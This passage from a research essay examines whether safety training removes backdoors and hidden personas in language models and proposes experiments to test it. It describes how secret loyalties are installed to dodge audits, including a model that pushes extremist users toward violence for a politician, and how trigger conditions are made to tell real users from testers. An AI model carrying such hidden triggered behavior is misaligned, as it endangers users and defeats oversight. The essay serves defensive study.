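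But that training gave the default persona a lot to learn. Betley's model already behaves well by default, so training on ordinary good answers would change the default little and leave little change to spread. Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that confined behaviors also depend on different parts of the computation than widespread ones. They replaced a fine-tuned model's internal activity with the original model's, either at the system prompt or at the tokens that open every reply. Replacing it at the system prompt tended to remove more of the confined behaviors, while replacing it at the opening tokens tended to remove more of the widespread ones. Corrective data without the trigger would never produce the activity that a confined behavior seems to depend on most. The analysis covered goblin mentions and reward hacking, so extending it to a whole persona is a guess.

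Dubiński and colleagues added another condition to the Hitler persona by repeating the fine-tuning with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the persona when the tags, the original trigger, appeared without the system prompt. With both present, those nine models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. A test with the tags alone would have suggested that the persona was almost gone.

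The low starting rates could mislead anyone who runs the missing test. A backdoor in one of Li and colleagues' Llama2 models lost about 1.4 in log-odds and stayed almost intact. The same loss would take the Hitler persona's 31% down to 10%, and its 11% down to 3%, which could make it look as if the persona had been removed.

### When the trigger is a judgment

A format trigger is easy to recognize, and a defender who suspected it could add it to the corrective data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models whose trigger is a judgment about the user. They define a narrow secret loyalty as an objective that favors a specific principal and operates only under a private activation condition. Outputs that favor the principal become more likely than in the original model only when that condition holds.

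In their three Qwen2.5 models, the principal is a politician. When a user shows signs of holding extreme views that would help that politician if acted on, the model encourages the user to act, even toward violence or sabotage. It treats everyone else as an ordinary assistant would. Its advice varies with the conversation but always aims to help the politician, so the behavior lies between a fixed response and a broad persona.

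The loyalty took far more training to install than a simple backdoor. Under the same fine-tuning setup, 896 examples were enough to make a fixed phrase produce a fixed declaration of love for the politician every time. It took about 60,000 training conversations for the loyalty to appear in 70% of the test conversations that met its condition. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the complexity of the response, but the trigger was also more complex.

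While installing the loyalty, Lamerton and Roger penalized any departure from the original model on ordinary conversations. Afterward, the 7-billion-parameter model's average KL divergence from the original on these conversations was 0.0043 nats per token. Corrective training on ordinary conversations would therefore have almost no error signal if the corrective answers came from the original model.

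The paper's closest evidence on further training comes from a dilution experiment. Lamerton and Roger held the number of exposures to poisoned examples at about 48,000 and mixed in increasing numbers of ordinary conversations. When the poisoned examples made up 12.5% of the data, the loyalty appeared in 61.5% of the conversations that met its condition. At 3.125%, which implies about 1.5 million ordinary exposures, it still appeared in 55.5%, a difference within the margin of error. But the poisoned examples kept reinforcing the loyalty throughout the run, so the result does not show that it would survive later training on 1.5 million ordinary conversations.

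Real conversations also include cases that nearly meet the condition, such as an angry person who supports the politician but has no violent plans, or an extremist who supports someone else. Lamerton and Roger put many examples of both kinds into the training data, each answered with a refusal. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model without these examples. The table shows how often each model displayed the loyalty.

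| Test conversation | Trained with near-instances | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme user, right politician | 69.5% | 77.0% |
| Right politician, condition absent | 1.5% | 22.0% |
| Extreme user, another politician | 0% | 19.0% |

Coverage is hard to define for a judged trigger because a conversation can resemble the condition to any degree, whereas a prompt either contains a password or does not. A better measure is the average probability that the model misbehaves on the corrective prompts. Suppose a corrective set happens to include 100 conversations with non-extreme supporters of the politician. At these rates, the model trained without near-instances would misbehave on about 22 of them, and each would give the training something to correct. The model trained with near-instances would misbehave on only one or two. An attacker who trains on near-instances therefore removes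 most of the errors through which accidental coverage could work.

Correcting near-instances might teach the model to draw the boundary more exactly without weakening the behavior inside it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar result for a language-switching backdoor. During further clean pre-training, the model quickly stopped reacting to strings that merely resembled the trigger, while the real trigger lost its effect only slowly. Decay is not always slow, since in the same study 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples reduced a different backdoor, in Llama-3.1-8B, almost to zero.

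Training on good answers to prompts that contain the real trigger has a more direct effect. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, trained models to show an unwanted trait when an instruction requested it, then repeated the training after replacing up to half of the bad answers under that instruction with good ones. The trait became rarer under the instruction roughly in proportion to the share replaced. Later corrective training could have a larger effect, because it would include no bad answers that keep teaching the trait.

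The trigger for a secret loyalty is hard to cover in safety training because genuine instances of it are hard to produce. Lamerton and Roger's full description of the trigger condition includes evidence that the situation is real and that the user is not a researcher testing the model. Conversations that the model recognized as invented would therefore add nothing to coverage.

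## Experiments that would separate the accounts

Four experiments could distinguish the accounts, and one includes the missing test of a triggered persona. The table uses the strict forms of the coverage and weak-storage accounts.

| Experiment | Strict coverage | Reach | Weak storage | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vary breadth and trigger separately | Only untriggered behaviors fade | Only untriggered behaviors fade | Only broad behaviors fade | Proposal |
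| 2. Put the trigger in 0 to 10% of the corrective data | No change at 0%, and the same curve for narrow and broad | Triggered examples on one subject repair the others | Broad behavior fades even at 0% | Partly run, on narrow behaviors |
| 3. Leave the trigger out and raise the error on clean prompts | No change at any level | No change unless clean prompts bring out the disposition | Broad behavior fades whenever the weights move | Partly run, mostly on narrow behaviors |
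| 4. Install a disposition openly and behind a trigger, then correct the open copy | Hidden copy stays | Both copies fall | Hidden copy falls if it is broad, even without an open copy | Partly run, with two triggers |

In all four, researchers should compare falls in log-odds, not in rates.

### Breadth and trigger in one model

The two-by-two table requires four copies of one chat model. Two would learn a narrow behavior, such as ending an answer with a fixed sentence, and two would learn a broad one, such as the reckless character that models acquire when trained on bad medical advice. In one copy of each pair, the behavior would appear only after a tag.

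Starting rates are fairly easy to match. Training on bad medical advice made about 40% of general answers misaligned in Soligo and colleagues' model. If the fixed sentence ends a random 40% of the training answers, the model should learn to produce it about that often. The amount of data used to install each behavior is harder to match, because a triggered behavior needs good answers to clean prompts as well as bad answers to tagged ones, and the same good answers would weaken an untriggered behavior. Researchers could match the number of bad examples in one set of runs and the total number of examples in another, then check that both sets give the same result.

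The researchers would then train all four copies on the same 10,000 HHH examples, none of which contains the tag. They would measure each behavior after 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, with and without the tag. The trigger effect is the average fall in log-odds for untriggered behaviors minus the average fall for triggered ones. The breadth effect is the average fall for broad behaviors minus the average fall for narrow ones. The coverage account predicts a large trigger effect and a breadth effect near zero, and the weak-storage account predicts the reverse.

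The reach account predicts the same result as the coverage account here. When a sentence ends 40% of all answers, the corrective data can correct as many errors as it would for a persona, so both untriggered behaviors should fade. This experiment can therefore rule weak storage in or out, but it can't separate coverage from reach.

### Adding the trigger to the corrective data

Researchers would vary coverage alone by keeping the same 10,000 corrective prompts and good answers and adding the tag to 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 of the prompts. The tag would trigger a narrow behavior in half of the models and a persona in the other half. In the two-weight model, the triggered rate after 1,000 training steps is 98.9%, 98.7%, 94% and 7%, respectively. The coverage account therefore predicts that the triggered rate will barely fall at first and then drop steeply as more prompts are tagged, with the same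 curve shape for both behaviors if they began equally strong.

A variant would put the tag only on cooking questions during safety training, to test whether the effect spreads to other topics. If the tag triggers a single disposition, the persona should also fade on tagged questions about money or history. If the persona is a collection of separate habits, only the cooking answers should improve.

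Removing a backdoor may depend more on the number of triggered examples in safety training than on their share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* argues that this holds for planting a backdoor. Comparing 10 triggered examples among 1,000 with 10 among 10,000 would test whether it also holds for removal. The same paper leaves open how well backdoors persist through realistic safety training.

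Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) ran part of this experiment in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They tried to implant eight backdoors in each of six models, which ranged from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each backdoor had a trigger of three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made it gloomy or cheerful, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed phrase, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

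Bouger and colleagues then trained each model further on web text. In 1% of the passages, one of the triggers appeared, followed by the passage's ordinary continuation. Twenty steps, with about 205 triggered passages out of 20,480, were more than enough to suppress the targeted backdoor. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same training without any triggers had no effect on the backdoors. They also varied the share of triggered passages, but they report its effect on the model's other backdoors, not on the targeted one. The other backdoors weakened quickly as the share rose and then leveled off. All eight behaviors are single habits, so the half of the experiment that concerns a hidden persona remains a proposal.

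### Changing the answers but not the prompts

The Llama replication, which used helpful and pirate answers, partly carried out the third experiment, but its two data sets differed in more than the size of the error. A full version would keep the clean prompts and training settings fixed and vary the answers, with one set from the model itself, one from a different model answering normally, and one in a new style.

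Intermediate datasets would help separate the effect of style from that of error. Dubiński and colleagues sorted false trivia answers by the probability a model assigned them, and researchers could sort good answers in an ordinary style the same way. If the less probable good answers weaken a backdoor more, the effect isn't specific to pirate speech.

The size of the error needs a careful definition. Suppose the model samples its training answers from its own distribution π. The average gradient at the first step is then exactly zero:

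Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The sums run over every possible answer y to the prompt x. Each sampled answer still changes the weights, but the changes cancel on average. Something similar happens when a model trains on web text after already training on a lot of it. The loss stays well above zero because no model can predict the next word exactly, but the gradients have little consistent direction. This may be why the trigger-free training in Bouger and colleagues' control run left the backdoors intact, since the models had just completed 50 steps on text from the same source. The best measure of the error signal is therefore the length of the *average* gradient, not the loss.

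The error-signal version of the coverage account predicts that a triggered behavior will decline more as the average gradient grows. The weak-storage explanation predicts that a broad behavior will fade even when the model trains on its own answers, if the weights move far enough. Researchers should therefore record how far the weights move in each run and add a run in which random noise moves them the same distance.

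It would be useful to add an arm that uses reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that, in a simple policy stored as a table, a trait cannot become more or less common if none of the available answers displays it. A backdoored model rarely displays its bad behavior on clean prompts, so reinforcement learning on those prompts should have almost no direct effect on that behavior. The training could still affect how the model responds to triggered prompts, because a neural network, unlike a table, uses shared weights for different prompts.

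### Correcting the copy in plain sight

The most direct way to test whether safety training affects triggered behavior is to install the same disposition in a model twice, once so that it appears on ordinary prompts and once so that it appears only after a tag. Researchers then correct the model on ordinary prompts and test it with the tag.

The result is easy to misread if researchers install the hidden copy first. In the two-weight model, the backdoored model starts with w0 = −5 and w1 = 10, so the log-odds of a bad answer after the trigger are 5. Suppose installing the open copy raises w0 to 5 and those log-odds to 15. A thousand corrective steps on clean prompts then lower w0 by 9.5, which leaves the log-odds at 5.5. The correction carried over fully to triggered prompts, but the hidden copy is slightly stronger than it was at the start because the correction removed only 9.5 of the 10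 that the open copy had added. Researchers therefore need to measure the hidden copy before installing the open copy, as well as before and after the correction.

The experiment also needs two comparison models with the same hidden copy and the same corrective data. One has no open copy, and the other has an open copy of a different disposition, such as a flattering character. If the reach account is right, the hidden copy will weaken only when the open copy matches it. If it weakens just as much with a mismatched open copy, the cause is more likely to be the larger error on clean prompts than a shared disposition.

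The closest existing work uses two triggers instead of an open copy and a hidden one. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) started with models that complied with harmful requests when a hidden trigger was present. They added a second backdoor with the same effect and a trigger they chose, "BadMagic", then trained the models on 200 refusals of harmful requests that contained "BadMagic". For comparison, they trained the original backdoored models to refuse harmful requests that contained no trigger. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied when the hidden trigger was present.

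| Hidden trigger | Before correction | After refusals without a trigger | After adding and removing the known backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

Removing the known backdoor nearly eliminated the hidden one, although the hidden trigger never appeared in the corrective data. With the random string as the hidden trigger, compliance was 83.8% before the known backdoor was added, 80.8% after it was added, and 1.0% after it was removed. The correction therefore did more than reverse a temporary increase caused by adding the known backdoor.

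This is good evidence that a correction can carry over from one context to another, but the carryover doesn't seem to depend on breadth. The correction also carried over in Mistral-7B for a backdoor that only inserted "You are stupid", and the rate of the insult fell from at least 96% to at most 3%. However, training out a known backdoor that produced the insult barely affected a hidden one that unlocked harmful answers. A correction apparently carries over only when the two backdoors produce the same behavior, even if that behavior is narrow.

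Iwahana and colleagues ran each training procedure once and tested harmful compliance on 99 prompts, so small differences in the table mean little. They also tried five other defenses, but none trained the model on refusals containing "BadMagic" *without* first adding the backdoor. That comparison would show whether the method depends on machinery the two backdoors share, or whether the model just learns to refuse requests that contain odd strings.

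Bouger and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as expected if reach matters, but so did removing the backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case. The two fixed-phrase backdoors mostly survived the removal of other kinds. All the triggers consisted of three rare words, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. To check, they replaced the cheerful backdoor's trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the cheerful one, while removing the cheerful one noticeably weakened the French one. This test covered only one pair, which had not been among those with the strongest transfer, so it can't settle how much the shared trigger pattern contributed.

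### Measuring the overlap of gradients

All four experiments infer the mechanism from behavior, but researchers can also measure it before correction begins. Ren's decomposition separates the coupling between two prompts from the error signal. For a triggered test prompt, let s be the log-probability of the bad answer minus that of a good answer. Let g be the average gradient of the loss on the corrective data. A small step of plain gradient descent changes s by about

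Δs ≈ −η · ‖∇s‖ · ‖g‖ · cos(∇s, g)

The double bars denote the length of a vector. The cosine measures the overlap between the two directions, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine should be near zero if a backdoor survives for lack of coupling, and ‖g‖ should be near zero if it survives for lack of error. In the two-weight model the overlap is large, with a cosine of 0.71, but ‖g‖ is only 0.007, so the backdoor hardly changes. Someone who measured only the overlap would have wrongly predicted that the backdoor would fade quickly. With the Adam optimizer, researchers should replace −ηg with the weight change that Adam would make.

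A second overlap tests generality more directly. Researchers can compute ∇s for the same pair of answers on a clean prompt and on a triggered one, then take the cosine between the two gradients. This shows whether making the bad answer less likely in one context would also make it less likely in the other, regardless of what the corrective data contain. On the reach account, the cosine should be higher for two contexts that draw on the same disposition than for two that don't. Random directions in a space of 8 billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, so a value of 0.01 could be meaningful. A fairer baseline is the overlap between gradients for two unrelated behaviors in the same model.

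The strongest test would forecast persistence across many behaviors. Researchers would compute Δs for 20 or more implanted behaviors, record the forecasts, and then correct every model with the same data. If the forecasts rank the behaviors correctly and including breadth doesn't improve them, breadth matters only through the overlap and error it produces. A forecast from one step could be wrong over thousands, because the gradients change as the model learns. Nadaf's forecasts of emergent misalignment remained largely accurate over a few hundred steps, but they covered installing a behavior, not removing it.

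Existing evidence is encouraging but indirect. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* reports that the similarity between clean and backdoor gradients is related to how well a backdoor survives. Bouger and colleagues looked at internal activity instead. For each removal, they measured how much each network component's response to a given trigger had changed, then compared this profile of changes with the one produced by removing that trigger's backdoor directly. Less of the backdoor remained when the two profiles were more similar, with rank correlations from about 0.7 to 0.95 across the six models.

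These correlations probably overstate how well the measure would predict an outcome, because they pool successive steps from the same training runs, and two quantities that both drift during training will be correlated anyway. The measure also requires a completed removal of the target backdoor as its reference, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't use it.

### Controls

Several details of training can change the results by as much as the factors under study, so each experiment needs these controls:

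- Match the length of good and bad answers, as Rao and colleagues did when they repeated their experiment.
- Compare corrections at the same loss of ability.
- Try both full fine-tuning and low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. Among the fifteen Llama backdoors described earlier, those installed by the low-rank method were much easier to remove. Iwahana and colleagues repeated their main result with full fine-tuning, but on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored only about 2 out of 10 for usefulness.
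- Use several learning rates for the correction, and keep the installing procedure the same in every arm. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* found that a backdoor's durability could depend on the optimizer that installed it, and on whether the normal answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad.
- Test the untouched model on the same prompts, both as it is and after the same corrective training.
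- Retrain each corrected model briefly on harmless data to test for suppression.
- Repeat the installation and the correction with several random seeds. When Dubiński and colleagues gave their inoculated Hitler models the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time, although only the seed differed.

### How many answers and how many training runs

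Low rates of misbehavior require large samples. In Dubiński and colleagues' corrected GPT-4o, 0.41% of answers were misaligned with the coding prompt and about 0.04% without it. The usual formula for the number of independent answers needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.0041 and p₂ = 0.0004, n is about 2,600. The formula is unreliable when one condition should produce only a single bad answer, and a standard correction for small counts raises n to about 3,100. Dubiński and colleagues had at most 2,400 answers per condition.

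Answers from one training run are not independent, because a run that turned out badly tends to give many bad answers. If each run supplies m answers, the effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between runs. Suppose the runs average 0.41% but vary with a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, so that some are near zero and others near 1%. Then ρ is about 0.005. With 800 answers per run, the divisor is about 5, and 2,400 answers from three runs are worth only about 480 independent ones. Reaching 2,600 would take 17 runs of that size. Even with unlimited answers from each run, it would take 13.

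This calculation applies most directly to comparisons between separately trained models. When the same models answer with and without a cue, some of the variation between runs cancels out. Answers to the same question are also clustered, so adding questions would help more than sampling more answers to the same eight.

Experiments need far fewer answers when the behavior starts at a higher rate. Distinguishing a 50% rate from a 20% rate takes only about 40 independent answers per condition, so the number of training runs becomes the main constraint. If results vary across runs of the same experiment with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, detecting a difference of 1.5 between two arms takes eight or nine runs in each.

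### Mixed outcomes

Some plausible results would not fit any of the accounts in its simple form. For example, with no triggers in the corrective data, a hidden persona might lose 2 in log-odds while an equally strong narrow backdoor loses 0.5. That would be evidence against strict coverage, but it would not establish weak storage. If the gradients on clean and triggered prompts overlap more for the persona than for the backdoor, a better explanation is that broad behaviors share more with ordinary conversation and so take more incidental damage. If the overlap is the same for both, weak storage becomes more credible, particularly if random noise also harms the persona more.

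In the open-copy experiment, the hidden copy might disappear and then return after harmless retraining, as the Llama backdoors did after pirate training. The reach account would then be right about the model's behavior, but the strict coverage account would be right about what its weights still store.

Including a few triggered prompts in the corrective data could also make the backdoor's trigger more precise, as adversarial training sometimes did in *Sleeper Agents*. In the coverage experiment, the model might learn to answer well when the tag appears on prompts like those in the corrective set, but still misbehave when it appears elsewhere. The measured rate of misbehavior would fall even though the model had only learned a narrower trigger. Researchers can detect this by testing the tag on subjects and in positions that the corrective set didn't include. If the behavior persists there,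 the corrective data covered the tag but not the full condition the model had learned.

Results may also differ between seeds, with a behavior vanishing in half of the runs and surviving intact in the others. Researchers should then report the runs separately, because an average of 50% would describe none of the models. They should also check whether gradient overlap, measured before correction, differed between the two groups. If it did, training on the same data can store a behavior in more than one way, and neither its breadth nor its trigger is enough to predict whether it will last.
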